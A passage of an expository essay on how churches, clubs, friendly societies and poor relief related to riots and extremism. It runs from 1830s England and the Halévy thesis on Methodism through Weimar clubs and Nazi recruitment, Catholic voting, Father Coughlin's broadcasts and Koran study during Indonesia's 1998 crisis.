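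They also found that riots spread more readily to parishes that had sent more petitions to Parliament, their measure of local political organization. The petitions asked for such things as the abolition of slavery or full rights for Catholics, according to *The Journal of Politics*. A companion paper, *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2021), estimates that this kind of spreading more than tripled the direct effect of changes in local conditions.

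By the definitions used here, local organization looks like an amplifier of unrest in 1830. But petitions measure organization only indirectly. Parishes that petitioned may have had more people who could read, or more contact with the outside world. Chapels also sent a large share of the anti-slavery petitions of those years, so the measure probably captures some chapel life. This fits poorly with the best-known theory about English chapels, that they kept the peace.

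### Did Methodism prevent a revolution?

Methodism began in the late 1730s as a revival movement within the Church of England, led by John Wesley, and became a separate church after his death in 1791. Members met each week in a "class" of about a dozen people under a leader, and paid a penny towards the costs. Professional ministers moved from place to place, so ordinary members did much of the preaching.

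The French historian Élie Halévy thought Methodism explained why England had escaped the revolutions that shook the Continent after 1789. He first approached the subject in a 1906 essay, which linked the first Methodist revival to an industrial crisis in 1739 and proposed that preachers had given a religious form to workers' despair. According to *Elie Halévy and the Birth of Methodism*, the essay already contained a central theme of his later argument. In his later history of England, Halévy argued that the country, with its unregulated factories and violent slumps, should have been headed for revolution if economic conditions alone decided such things. But a revolt needs leaders, and in his view Methodism had already won over the most capable working men. It taught them sobriety and self-control, gave them posts of responsibility and helped some of them rise into the middle class, so they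 had no wish to lead an uprising when a crisis came.

This claim is more careful than the idea that sermons made the masses docile, and the difference matters for the most common objection, that there were too few Methodists to transform a nation. According to The Victorian Web, this is largely why few historians have accepted the thesis. In 1811, when the Luddite attacks began, roughly 150,000 of the ten million people in England and Wales were Methodists, or 1.5%. By 1831 there were about 300,000 among fourteen million, or 2%. Chapels drew more people than they enrolled, but even if three people attended for every member, only about 6% of the population would have attended in 1831.

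Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian, pressed this objection in *Methodism and the Threat of Revolution in Britain* (1957). But a small number of Methodists could still have made a difference if they were the people who would otherwise have led a revolt. In Granovetter's threshold model, a riot can stall because a single person stays at home. The Methodists' occupations offer some evidence on whether they were potential leaders. Hempton's *Evangelical revival and society* cites research showing that artisans and miners were heavily over-represented in the chapels outside the Church of England in the early nineteenth century, while laborers were under-represented. So the chapels were recruiting from the same groups that produced the Luddites, and were much weaker among the farm laborers who made up most of the Swing rioters.

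That pattern could be read as support for Halévy, since the biggest wave of rioting came from the people the chapels had reached least. But those laborers had also just lost their winter wages, and the Luddites came from some of the most Methodist districts in England. Jabez Bunting, a Wesleyan minister then working in Halifax, noted with alarm that six of the 17 men hanged at York were the sons of Methodists.

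Hobsbawm's second objection, as Hempton summarizes it, was that Methodism and political radicalism grew in roughly the same places, at about the same time and for similar reasons. If so, chapels can't have drawn much support away from radical politics.

Thompson agreed with Halévy that Methodism worked against revolution, but did not see this as a good thing. He argued that workers turned to religion after political defeat, when they had lost hope of changing this world and looked to the next. He called the religious revivals a "chiliasm of despair", chiliasm being the belief that Christ will soon return to rule for a thousand years. Hobsbawm later came to a similar view, writing with George Rudé that religion offered defeated militants compensation. Jaffe (1989), in *The “Chiliasm of Despair” Reconsidered*, describes this view as widely accepted among labor historians.

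Under Thompson's theory, Methodist membership should jump after a defeat and stagnate while political hopes are high. National figures fit this only in part. Membership of the Wesleyans, the largest Methodist body, grew in every year of the Luddite crisis, during the attacks as well as after them. It then fell by about 5,000 in the year after Peterloo, the 1819 reform meeting in Manchester at which cavalry charged the crowd. This fall fits the theory, because radical feeling was at its height.

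Another explanation is that ministers were expelling radicals. The government had threatened to restrict traveling preachers, on whom the organization relied, and Wesleyan leaders were anxious to prove their loyalty. Hempton describes a superintendent in Manchester who expelled 400 members in his first year and wrote of his plan to "crush" the remaining troublemakers one by one. Preachers even expelled Sunday school pupils and teachers for wearing radical emblems.

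Growth was rapid again between 1832 and 1834, after the Reform Act had left most workers without a vote. Despair at this defeat could explain the growth, but so could cholera, which had reached England shortly before and was frightening people into chapel. There were too few episodes, and too much else was happening, for the national totals to show whether Hobsbawm or Thompson is right.

A third historian, W. R. Ward, rejected the idea that religion and radicalism were rivals. The established church was closely allied with the landowners, so a laborer who led a prayer meeting in a cottage was already defying both. Hempton finds this the most persuasive account and adds that contemporaries were just as divided. Radical leaders saw Methodism as a distraction, while Anglican bishops saw it as an English version of the excitement in France. Both could have been right about different chapels,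 since the Wesleyan leadership was determined to be respectable but had limited control over what people said in village meeting rooms.

Hempton concludes that Halévy's thesis can't be tested, because Methodism was only one of many things that might have kept England stable. Parliament also responded to public opinion to some extent, the aristocracy made concessions in time, and there were very few real revolutionaries. The Victorian Web's *Religious Revival and the Transformation of English Sensibilities* reports that the American historian Gertrude Himmelfarb thought most historians wrongly assumed that someone had refuted Halévy.

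Perhaps no one can test why England as a whole had no revolution, because it is a single case. But the claim about chapels could be tested by comparing parishes. If chapels were buffers, parishes with a Methodist chapel should have had fewer riots than parishes with the same number of threshing machines but no chapel. None of the historians in this debate made that comparison; they argued from national membership and from particular towns. Caprettini and Voth had the right data on machines and riots, but their published list of parish characteristics includes no measure of religion. So there is good evidence here that machines caused unrest, but no comparable evidence on whether chapels reduced it.

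Studies of single coalfields come closest to testing whether chapels reduced unrest. Jaffe used the account books of the Primitive Methodists, a more working-class branch of Methodism, to follow their revival in County Durham alongside the miners' strikes of 1831–1832. Hempton mentions that Robert Moore, who also studied Durham mining villages, concluded that Methodism reduced class conflict. Local records like these give much better dates than national totals, but a study of one district can't show what its miners would have done without their chapels.

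### Preachers as organizers

Chapels taught their members how to run an organization. Class leaders learned to keep a list of names, collect weekly pennies and notice who had stopped coming, and lay preachers learned to speak to a crowd. Few other institutions taught working people these skills, which were just as useful in a union. Jaffe infers from the memoirs of John Wilson, a Durham miners' leader, that miners sometimes chose union representatives for their ability to read and explain things.

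The most famous case comes from the Dorset village of Tolpuddle, where George Loveless was a farm laborer and Methodist lay preacher. By his account, the local farmers had agreed to pay the same wages as their neighbors, but then cut weekly pay from nine shillings to eight, then to seven, and threatened to cut it to six. In 1833 Loveless and other laborers formed the Friendly Society of Agricultural Labourers. Unions had been legal since 1824, but new members of this one swore a secret oath, and the authorities prosecuted six of the men under a 1797 law passed after a naval mutiny. In March 1834 a judge sentenced them to seven years' transportation to Australia. Tens of thousands marched through London in protest, and the government pardoned the men in 1836.

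Rioters had attacked machines in Dorset only three years before the Tolpuddle union began. Loveless and his friends faced much the same poverty, but they wrote a rulebook and tried to bargain. This roughly fits Oberschall's theory, which predicts that organized people protest more and destroy less. We can't tell from one village whether the chapel made the difference, and Loveless may have been unusually patient. It would still be a mistake to count the episode as unrest, because the laborers neither rioted nor damaged property. They were convicted over an oath. James Frampton, the magistrate who pursued them, had also confronted the Swing rioters in 1830, and seems to have seen little difference between a union and a mob.

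Chartism, the mass campaign for the vote that began a few years later, had many more such people. *The Role of Methodism in the Chartist Movement* cites figures published by the campaigner William Lovett in 1837, according to which only 840,000 of about six million adult men, or 14%, could vote. The Chartists borrowed many chapel practices, including open-air camp meetings, hymns and small weekly classes whose members paid a penny each. They also recruited preachers, with mixed results.

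Joseph Rayner Stephens was a Wesleyan minister until 1834, when he fell out with the church's leaders over his campaign against the Church of England's privileges. He became one of the most popular Chartist speakers, and in 1838 he told a crowd in Newcastle that the town should burn before its people accepted the new workhouses, which separated husbands from wives. He went to prison for 18 months. Thomas Cooper, a former Wesleyan lay preacher, was in the Staffordshire Potteries during the great strikes of August 1842. He preached to a huge crowd on a Sunday about the commandment against murder, and the next day he urged the strikers to stay out until the Charter became law and to keep the peace. Within hours, part of the crowd was attacking a police office and burning the houses of magistrates and clergymen. Cooper was jailed for two years.

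Cooper's case is a warning against assuming that leaders who can rouse a crowd can also restrain it. He had every advantage of chapel training and could gather thousands of people and persuade them to strike, but he couldn't stop some of them from rioting. Unlike members of a union branch or a Methodist class, most of the crowd had no lasting connection with him and nothing to lose by disobeying him.

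These cases include only people who became famous, so they can't show how many lay preachers led protests and how many told their neighbors to go home. Thompson seems to have felt this difficulty. According to *EP Thompson and the psychic terror of Methodism*, he repeatedly mentions in his hostile chapters on Methodism that radicals were coming out of its ranks.

### Friendly societies as insurance and as cover

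The Tolpuddle laborers sensibly called their union a friendly society. Friendly societies were clubs whose members paid in a few pence a week and drew money when they were ill, with a payment for the funeral when they died. They reached far more people than Methodism did. Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, count 674,000 members in 1803, when the country had about 1.7 million families, so perhaps 40% of households belonged to one. Fifteen Yorkshire parishes surveyed in the 1790s had at least 144 societies, with roughly one member for every four households.

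Members of friendly societies were mostly skilled workers, such as carpenters, tailors and bakers, and the poorest laborers often couldn't afford the dues. Like any local fund, a society would also have run short if a whole village of hand-threshers had needed help at once, so friendly societies protected people much better against ordinary misfortune than against losing work to machines.

Friendly societies were also useful to people who wanted to organize. Parliament had given the societies legal protection in 1793, hoping they would keep workers off poor relief. After it banned trade unions in 1799, workers could no longer lawfully combine to raise wages, but they could still meet every week at an inn, elect officers and keep a locked box of money, provided the money was for sickness and burials. The Yorkshire croppers' association, known as the Institution, collected money for sick members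 and also organized resistance to shearing machines. A parliamentary committee condemned it in 1806, and five or six years later croppers had turned to breaking the machines.

Suppressing the organization may have contributed to the violence, as Tocqueville might have predicted, but the machines had also spread in the meantime and trade had collapsed. We cannot count how many societies doubled as unions, because those that hid it successfully left no record of it. Greif and Iyigun could not estimate how friendly societies and charities affected riots, because they found no systematic figures on them.

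### Public relief and food riots

Under the Old Poor Law of 1601, every parish had to tax its property owners to support its poor. Nobody had to join a group or hold a particular belief to qualify. This makes poor relief a useful comparison for the chapels and clubs, because it provided material help with very little of the belonging they offered. The sums were large for the time. In 1803 relief came to about 9% of the income of the poorer half of households, and in the 1780s England spent 7.5 times as much per person on relief as France.

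In a 1797 survey of the poor, Sir Frederick Eden argued that labor-saving machines made the country richer but threw industrious people out of work, and that poor relief could reduce the harm. Greif and Iyigun build on this argument in *Social Organizations, Violence & Modern Growth* (2013), reporting that English counties with more relief had fewer riots and more patents. They suggest that relief encouraged invention partly by making violent resistance less likely.

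Greif and Iyigun's main study compares the local taxes available for relief in 39 counties at six dates between 1685 and 1815 with the number of food riots in the years that followed each date. Food riots, in which crowds seized grain or forced sellers to lower their prices, were the most common form of economic disorder. In the basic comparison, a county with one standard deviation more relief per person had about 50% fewer food riots, and nearly 60% fewer when they left out the years after 1815. Relief seems to have affected whether a county had any riots more than how many it had.

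The result is less solid than those percentages suggest. Over the whole period, it is not statistically significant once the analysis controls for changes that affected every county at once, such as a run of bad harvests. If the later years are left out, it remains significant with that control, but only weakly in the main version of the analysis. The tax figures are also an upper limit on what parishes could spend on the poor, since some of the money went to other local needs.

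The relationship reversed after 1815, and between 1816 and 1830 counties with more relief had more food riots. Greif and Iyigun think that relief had begun to speed up population growth, which left more people competing for the same work and food. A simpler possibility is that parishes spent the most where laborers were poorest and most likely to riot. Threats of violence could also win more relief, in which case riots would have raised spending even while relief was making them less common.

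The reversal matters for automation because it came in the years when threshing machines spread through the countryside. However, the study mainly measures food riots, so it provides little direct evidence about machine-breaking. Greif and Iyigun separately found that protests over land and enclosure were more common where relief was higher. A family that had lost its right to graze a cow on the common might accept parish relief and still want that right back.

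## Clubs, churches and extremist movements between the world wars

Economists have compared towns in interwar Germany using counts of the clubs in each town and the people who joined the Nazi Party there. Historians of English Methodism never made a similar comparison of riots in parishes with and without chapels.

After its defeat in the First World War, Germany became a democracy, the Weimar Republic. Hyperinflation wiped out savings in 1922–23, and by 1932 the Great Depression had left about six million people, more than one worker in four, unemployed. The Nazi Party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, 18.3% in 1930 and about 37% in July 1932. Its leader, Adolf Hitler, became chancellor in January 1933. These economic shocks had little to do with machinery, but the period is useful for studying extremism because the Nazis openly opposed democracy and kept a private army. Joining them is therefore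 much better evidence of extremism than an ordinary protest vote.

### Counting clubs and party members

For *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) searched archives and town halls for city directories from the 1920s that listed local clubs. The directories they found covered 229 towns and cities and listed 22,127 associations. Sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' societies made up more than 45% of the total, and military associations another 13.5%. The researchers used these counts to calculate each town's association density, leaving out religious and political associations such as parish groups.

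They measured Nazi recruitment from a sample of the party's membership cards, which included 9,169 people who joined in these towns between 1925 and January 1933. They excluded later members because opportunists rushed to join once Hitler was in power. In towns with above-median association density, about 35 of every 1,000 inhabitants joined, compared with 28 in the other towns, a difference of 27%.

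Differences between towns could explain some of the link between clubs and Nazi party membership. Catholics and factory workers formed fewer such clubs and were also less likely to join the Nazis, and small towns had more clubs per head. After accounting for town size and the shares of Catholics and blue-collar workers, Satyanath and colleagues still found that towns with one standard deviation more clubs per head had at least 15% faster entry into the party. The Nazi vote share in these towns was also higher, by about 0.9 percentage points in 1928, when the average was 3.4%, and by 1.4 points in March 1933, when the average was 40%.

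Clubs therefore mattered most while the Nazi party was small. Between 1925 and 1928, when the party's yearly growth in a typical town averaged 34%, one standard deviation more club density added about 18 percentage points. From 1929 to 1932, when growth averaged 63%, it added fewer than six points, because most people already knew a party member and didn't need a club to meet one.

Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had been active in two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the Nazi Party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to win over many others. Another party member recalled that he had thought of the Nazis as criminals until he learned that a calm, quiet colleague he respected was one of their local leaders. The sociologist Helmut Anheier found that, among party members who had joined without a local branch, those with four or more ties to civic groups were 18 times as likely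 to found one as those with none.

Some towns may have been fonder of both clubs and nationalism. To address this, Satyanath and colleagues used an instrument from the 1860s that combined the number of gymnasts in each town's clubs with the number of singers it sent to a festival in Nuremberg. Towns where clubs were strong in the 1860s still had more of them 60 years later. The early clubs mostly wanted a united Germany with a parliament and free speech, and their strength doesn't predict votes for nationalist or anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912, so they plausibly affected Nazi recruitment only through the clubs of the 1920s. The instrument gave estimates two to four times as large as the simple comparison, probably because a count of clubs is a crude measure of how many people belonged to them.

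The link is weaker when Satyanath and colleagues compare only towns in the same German state. The simple estimate falls by about half and is only marginally significant, while the instrumental-variable estimate stays large but is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They regard this test as too strict because the states had decided how freely clubs could form in the nineteenth century. That's a fair point, but states also differed in policing and politics, which could explain part of the link.

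### Did the kind of club matter?

The table shows how much Nazi Party entry rose with the density of clubs, including veterans' associations and chess clubs. Each figure is the rise, in standard deviations, for one additional standard deviation of club density.

| Clubs and towns compared | Change in Nazi Party entry |
|---|---|
| All clubs, all towns | +0.25 |
| Military clubs | +0.29 |
| Civic clubs, such as chess, hiking and music | +0.24 |
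| Bonding clubs | +0.29 |
| Bridging clubs | +0.17 |
| All clubs, Prussia | +0.14 (not significant) |
| All clubs, other states with unstable governments | +0.44 |
| All clubs, other states with stable governments | −0.02 (not significant) |

The civic clubs had no nationalist or military purpose, yet they predict Nazi recruitment almost as well as the military ones. Bridging clubs also predict it, which is more surprising because the political scientist Robert Putnam had argued that ties across social groups should always be benign. These clubs may have been somewhat less harmful than bonding clubs, but the difference is mostly too small to distinguish from chance. They may also have mixed social groups less than the label suggests. The study counts a chess club as bridging because anyone could join, but no one knows whether Catholics and socialists actually did.

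Workers' associations had a smaller and less reliable link with Nazi recruitment. The Communists tended to win fewer votes where clubs were dense, so clubs did not help every radical party. The link between clubs and Nazi recruitment therefore does not seem to reflect a general taste for joining things, although the other parties' membership records, which would settle the question, are not readily available.

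### What changed under stable governments

The most important result is that the link between clubs and Nazi recruitment varied with a state's political stability. Satyanath and colleagues rated each state's stability from 1918 to July 1932 by three measures: how long its longest-serving government lasted, how long its longest-serving party was in office, and how much of the time at least one of the three main pro-democratic parties was in government. They treated Prussia separately because it contained about half of the towns. The link was very strong in the less stable of the remaining states, absent in the more stable ones, and weak in Prussia, which was also stable.

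Under stable governments, the link between clubs and extremism was about zero, so clubs there neither amplified extremism nor buffered against it. The Nazis could also succeed without the help of clubs. Anhalt, which ranks first for stability, had a Nazi-led government by the spring of 1932.

It is also unclear how stable governments made a difference. Citizens may have trusted them more, and so had less interest in a radical alternative. But Prussia regularly banned Nazi and Communist demonstrations, outlawed party uniforms in public and for long periods stopped Hitler from speaking. Firm policing may have mattered as much as trust, and the study can't separate the two. The comparison outside Prussia rests on only 106 towns in a handful of states, which may have differed in other ways.

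The study's main weakness as evidence about buffers is that it doesn't test whether the same rise in unemployment produced more Nazi recruits where clubs were dense. Local unemployment in 1933 had no significant link with recruitment, and the effect of clubs was strongest before 1929, when the economy was recovering. At most, the study shows that clubs helped build the organization that later exploited the Depression.

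### Clubs without a party

Berman (1997), in *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic*, proposed an explanation for why ordinary clubs were so useful to the Nazis, starting in the 1870s. Voting rights in Germany were broad by then, but the liberal parties of the Protestant middle class remained small circles of local notables who did little between elections. People who felt ignored by these parties joined clubs and leagues instead, so clubs flourished when politics was failing. Most clubs drew on a single group, with socialists, Catholics and middle-class Protestants each having their own choirs and bird-watching clubs.

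After the inflation of 1922–23, middle-class voters left the liberal and conservative parties but kept going to their clubs. Many became loyal to the Stahlhelm, a veterans' organization with more than half a million members at its peak. It drew people from different classes and regions and gave them a real say in how it was run, as advocates of civic life recommend, but it also wanted rearmament and more territory for Germany.

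Until the late 1920s, the Nazis concentrated on urban workers, with little success. They then turned to the middle class and farmers, and set out to recruit people who already belonged to many groups. By January 1933, about a quarter of Marburg's voluntary groups had at least one Nazi Party member. The party was more methodical in the countryside. Its head of farm policy, Walther Darré, had members join every kind of rural organization, including cooperatives and riding clubs. His main target was the Reichslandbund, a farmers' league with 5.6 million members. Nazis took over its lower posts first, then one of its four presidencies, and in 1932 the league endorsed the party.

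Berman concludes that associations are a "politically neutral multiplier", supporting a government that deals with people's grievances and undermining one that doesn't. The later statistics on stable states loosely fit this argument. They measure how long governments lasted, and a government can last without dealing with people's grievances.

Berman returned to the subject in *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021) and put more weight on whether clubs bring divided groups together or keep them apart. The figures for bridging clubs offer little support for this emphasis, unless those clubs were more segregated than they looked.

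Not everyone accepts this account of Weimar. *Civil Society and Democracy* (2009) argues that Berman misinterprets German civic life and gives the state too much importance. The historians Oded Heilbronner and Matthias Schmidt studied the Black Forest and concluded that the Nazis benefited because local clubs weakened after 1930. The study of 229 towns can't rule this out, because it counts each town's clubs only once, as near to 1925 as possible, and so can't show which clubs were failing when the Depression began.

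Evidence from Italy is also mixed. Satyanath and colleagues cite Dylan Riley, who found that associations helped fascism grow across 20 regions, and Spencer Wellhofer, who found that civic society held fascism back in some elections.

### Catholics and socialists

In Germany, two large groups, the supporters of the Social Democrats and of the Catholic Centre Party (Zentrum), had many associations and mostly resisted the Nazis. In *Political Immunization and Political Confessionalism*, the political scientist Walter Dean Burnham (1972) compared their parties to churches. Each party gave its supporters an account of the world and a community, so voting for another party was rather like leaving the faith. Burnham called this political confessionalism. The Protestant middle class had nothing like it, and when its parties disappointed it, little kept it from voting for the Nazis.

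Between 1928 and July 1932, Germany's two liberal parties fell from nearly 14% of the vote to about 2%, while the Catholic Zentrum and its Bavarian sister party stayed at about 15%. The Social Democrats and Communists together slipped only from about 40% to 36%, but many votes moved from the Social Democrats to the Communists, who, like the Nazis, rejected parliamentary democracy. The socialist community was therefore less successful at keeping workers loyal to the republic than at keeping them from the Nazis.

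Berman agrees that the Zentrum and the Social Democrats held their voters because each had close ties to many kinds of associations. But Berman also holds the two parties partly responsible for the republic's collapse, because they kept Catholics and workers apart from everyone else. An organization can protect its own members while making it harder for the country to form a government.

Burnham's theory leaves open whether the community itself or its leaders protected Catholics. In *Elite Influence?*, Spenkuch and Tillmann (2014) argue that the leaders did. After the Nazis' success in the September 1930 election, Germany's Catholic bishops condemned the party. The diocese of Mainz forbade Catholics to join it and refused the sacraments to those who did. One village priest reportedly told parishioners that there was no bigger sin than voting for Hitler. The Protestant churches stayed officially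 neutral.

In Germany's November 1932 election, Protestants were three to four times as likely as Catholics to vote for the Nazis, a gap of about 28 percentage points. Across 982 counties, the share of Catholics alone explains more than 40% of the variation in the Nazi vote.

Catholic counties were also more rural and had less unemployment, so Spenkuch and Tillmann used the religion of each county's sixteenth-century prince as an instrument for its Catholic share. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 allowed each German prince to decide the religion of his territory. Nearly 400 years later, the Catholic share of the population was still about 43 percentage points higher in counties whose prince had stayed Catholic than in similar counties with a Protestant prince. The instrument gave almost the same estimate as the simple comparison. A prince's choice may have affected later votes in other ways,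 but the conclusion holds unless those other effects exceeded about 12.5 points.

### When the priest favored the Nazis

This shows that Catholics voted differently, but not that they did so because of the bishops. The best evidence on that point comes from priests who disobeyed. The historian Kevin Spicer had identified 138 Catholic clergy who joined the Nazi Party or publicly supported it. Spenkuch and Tillmann found that in municipalities within ten kilometers of one of them, the gap between Catholics and Protestants in the March 1933 election was at least ten percentage points smaller than elsewhere.

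In 1924, when the party first took part in national elections, the gap was just as large where these priests lived as elsewhere, which suggests that Catholics there did not already lean towards the Nazis. They could still have changed their minds before their priest did. The list of 138 names is surely incomplete, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

The voting gap was also 10 to 14 points smaller in cities, where a priest was less likely to know who came to Mass and how they talked about politics. It was much smaller in counties where few Catholics had voted for the Zentrum in 1920, before the Nazis were a major party. Catholics in those counties heard the same warnings from the bishops, but they weren't in the habit of following the church's political advice.

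The church had warned against communism since at least 1921, yet Catholics were as likely as Protestants to vote Communist. Spenkuch and Tillmann explain this with a simple model. Voters dislike a party more the further it is from their own views, and Catholics also pay a social penalty if they vote for anyone but the Zentrum:

*cost of a vote = (distance from the party)² + penalty, if the party is not the Zentrum*

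The church could keep Catholics who preferred another party only if they found its own party, the Zentrum, a tolerable second choice. Suppose political views run from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, with the Communists at 0.1, the Zentrum at 0.6 and the Nazis at 0.9. Voters choose the party with the lowest score, which is the squared distance between their views and the party's, plus a penalty of 0.09 for any party other than the Zentrum. A right-wing Catholic at 0.8 is closest to the Nazis, but the Nazis score 0.10 and the Zentrum 0.04, so this voter stays with the Zentrum. A left-wing Catholic at 0.2 is closest to the Communists, who also score 0.10, but the Zentrum scores 0.16, so this voter defects.

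That would be an important limit on what any institution can do for people who have lost their work. A church or union may steer members away from extremists on one side, where it can offer an acceptable alternative, but have no influence over members tempted by the other. The model fits the votes, but it assumes the parties' positions, and the Communist vote could have other explanations, such as that workers who voted Communist had stopped listening to priests long before.

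Spenkuch and Tillmann reject the idea that a close-knit community protected Catholics from Nazism. If neighbors mattered, they argue, the gap in Nazi support between Protestants and Catholics should have been widest where Catholics were the large majority, and it wasn't. They also note that towns with more clubs had more Nazi voters. This second argument is weaker because the count of clubs left out religious ones, so it doesn't show what effect Catholic associations had. Still, secular clubs were linked to Nazi recruitment just as strongly in towns with a Catholic majority as in Protestant towns.

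### Shallow Christianity

Another theory is that the Nazis appealed to people whose Christian faith was weak. The movement borrowed heavily from religion, with martyrs, relics and a leader whom its propaganda called Germany's redeemer. Becker and Voth (2022), in *From the Death of God to the Rise of Hitler*, propose that this substitute faith did best where Christianity had never taken deep root. Ordinary people had often converted one another in areas once under Roman rule, while kings and nobles imposed Christianity centuries later further north and east.

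Nearly everyone belonged to a church, so membership can't measure depth of belief. Becker and Voth instead combined three indirect measures: how many soldiers killed in the First World War had Christian first names, how common superstitions such as belief in clairvoyance were in a 1930s folklore survey, and how many of an area's notable people had religious occupations. In places that scored as less Christian, more people joined the Nazi party, and it won more votes in every election except 1928. Distance from medieval monasteries and the location of old pagan sites also predicted Nazi support.

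They then compared people living in the same town, which removes many differences between regions. Those with Christian first names were less likely to be members of the Nazi Party, and its local leaders were even less likely to have such names than its ordinary members. Differences between bishops or governments can't explain this, since neighbors mostly lived under the same ones. But a family that called its son Siegfried may have been more nationalist or richer, as well as less devout. The three signs also overlap only partly, as the combined score captures about 43% of their total variation.

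This theory complicates the work on Catholic voting. Becker and Voth find that areas with shallow Christianity were more likely to turn Protestant in the first place. If so, Protestant and Catholic areas differed before the princes chose a religion, and some of the gap in Nazi votes may come from that older difference. Spenkuch and Tillmann had tested a related idea using records of Easter communion and church attendance, and found that the gap was no smaller where Catholics were less observant. The best evidence for each theory is hard to explain with the other, so both may be partly right. Family belief may have affected who was attracted to the Nazis, while the bishops affected how Catholics voted. In Italy, too, towns with fewer religious first names gave more support to the Fascists.

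### Father Coughlin's radio sermons

Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest, became one of the best-known extremists in the United States during the Depression. He broadcast from a parish near Detroit to tens of millions of listeners. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in the 1932 presidential election but had turned against him by 1936, when Coughlin backed a third-party candidate. By the end of 1938 he was spreading anti-Semitic propaganda and making excuses for Nazi Germany.

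People who listened to Coughlin's radio program may already have agreed with him, so a survey of listeners couldn't show whether he persuaded them. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, the economist Tianyi Wang (2021) instead used differences in radio reception caused by terrain. Wang found the stations that carried the program and calculated how strong their signal was in each county. High ground blocks radio waves, so two counties at the same distance from a station can have very different reception. Wang compared counties that would have received equally strong signals over flat ground, so the remaining differences in signal strength came from the terrain between the stations and the counties.

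A one standard deviation increase in exposure to Coughlin's broadcasts reduced Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points. Roosevelt won about 61% nationally, so the effect was far too small to change the result. It was larger in counties with more Catholics. A separate comparison, based on Coughlin's shift from supporting Roosevelt in 1932 to opposing him in 1936, gave similar results.

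Wang also found that places with more exposure to the broadcasts in the late 1930s were more likely to have a branch of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization, and later bought fewer war bonds. The Bund was small, and a local branch might have had only a few dozen members, so its presence reveals little about how most listeners felt. But it does suggest that a priest on the radio could help extremists organize in places he had never visited.

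### What separated the groups that resisted

Religious doctrine can't be the whole explanation, because Coughlin and the German bishops belonged to the same church. Doctrine may have helped, as the evidence on first names suggests, but German Catholics near a pro-Nazi priest voted more like Protestants even though they shared other Catholics' creed. In both countries, what religious leaders said about politics seems to have mattered more than what the church taught about God. Coughlin had more influence in Catholic counties, which suggests that the trust that helped German bishops keep voters from supporting the Nazis could also lead people towards a demagogue.

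Leaders also needed a political alternative to offer their members. The bishops could direct Catholics to a democratic party that defended Catholic schools and had served in every national governing coalition from 1919 to 1932. The bishops' warnings had much less effect where Catholics did not usually vote for that party. Most gymnastics clubs and choirs took no political position, and the parties their members had once supported were collapsing. Many members saw staying out of politics as a virtue, but it meant nobody in the club had a reason to object when a popular club officer began recruiting for the Nazis.

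Stable government seems to have made that neutrality less dangerous. In the more stable German states, even dozens of clubs in a town gave the Nazis no detectable benefit. It is less clear whether communities with strong leaders also needed stable government. Catholics in much of Germany resisted the Nazis while national politics was collapsing, so they could do without stable government for at least a few years.

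Catholic communities' resistance to the Nazis depended on their leaders. On March 23, 1933, the Zentrum, the Catholic party, voted for the law that gave Hitler dictatorial powers, and five days later the bishops withdrew their general warnings against the Nazis. Spenkuch and Tillmann (2017), in *Who voted (and didn’t) for Hitler, and why?*, report that ordinary Catholics' resistance, compared with that of Protestants, then collapsed too. The evidence for this collapse is only suggestive, because free elections had ended and the study had to rely on indirect signs of support. But the parishes, associations and beliefs were much the same in April as in February, and the most obvious change within the church was what its leaders told people to do.

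## Economic crises that pushed people towards religious groups

Most German Catholics belonged to their church long before the Depression, so the bishops were influencing existing members. An economic crisis can also change who belongs to a religious group. In Indonesia, Brazil and the United States, people who lost income became more active in religion or moved to a more demanding church. In Brazil, the churches that grew this way also gained votes.

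### Koran study in a currency crisis

Between 1997 and 1998, the Indonesian rupiah fell from 2,400 to 16,000 per dollar, and food prices rose by about 160%. Riots in Jakarta in May 1998 killed roughly 1,200 people, and Suharto, who had ruled for three decades, resigned. Nearly nine in ten Indonesians are Muslim, and during the crisis many families started attending *pengajian* or went more often. At these meetings, neighbors read the Koran together in Arabic and a leader explains how it applies to their lives.

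Chen (2008), in *Club Goods and Group Identity*, used an Indonesian government survey that followed 8,140 households in 100 villages from May 1997, just before the crisis, to August 1999. Chen measured each household's distress by the fall in its monthly nonfood spending per person. On average, this spending fell by $4.70, from $7.34. Part of the drop probably reflects the collapse of the rupiah, since these figures are in dollars, but Chen got similar results after adjusting for Indonesian prices instead.

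Comparing families that lost more with those that lost less would be misleading, because a Koran group that helps its members also reduces the losses that led them to join. Chen therefore looked at two kinds of household that the crisis affected differently for reasons unrelated to piety. Families who owned wetland could grow rice, and its price rose by up to 280%. Government employees, who in the villages were mostly teachers and health workers, had salaries fixed by law while prices soared. Each hectare of wetland reduced the fall in monthly spending by $1.13, and a government job increased it by $2.04.

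In August 1998 the survey asked households whether they had increased or reduced their Koran study over the past three months. Chen scored an increase as +1 and a decrease as −1. Before any adjustment for other differences, government households lost $4.80 more in spending than the rest, and their average score was 0.068 higher, or 0.014 per dollar lost. The same calculation for rice growers gives 0.016. The results are reassuringly close, given that government households did badly and rice growers did relatively well. With adjustments, Chen estimates that each dollar lost made a household about two percentage points more likely to increase its Koran study, or roughly nine points for the average loss.

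Each dollar lost also made a family about 1% more likely to move a child to an Islamic school, even though these schools charged more than secular ones and did less to raise a child's later earnings. The estimate is only weakly significant, but in two national surveys, the share of Muslim families with school-age children who used Islamic schools rose from 18% in 1997 to 30% in 1999.

Chen then checked two similar groups that the crisis affected much less. Owners of dry fields have a lot in common with rice growers, and service workers are about as well educated as government staff. Neither showed any real change in Koran study. A year later, when the currency was steady, owning wetland or having a government job no longer predicted changes in Koran study.

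The main statistical weakness is that the two groups predict spending rather poorly. They score 7.2 on a standard test of an instrument's strength, and economists usually want at least 10, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Why a bank made a difference

In villages with a bank, a microfinance lender or a small-loan program, the same loss of spending had about 80% less effect on Koran study. This suggests that many people went to Koran study partly for material help, since lenders can provide credit but not comfort or a religious explanation for rising prices.

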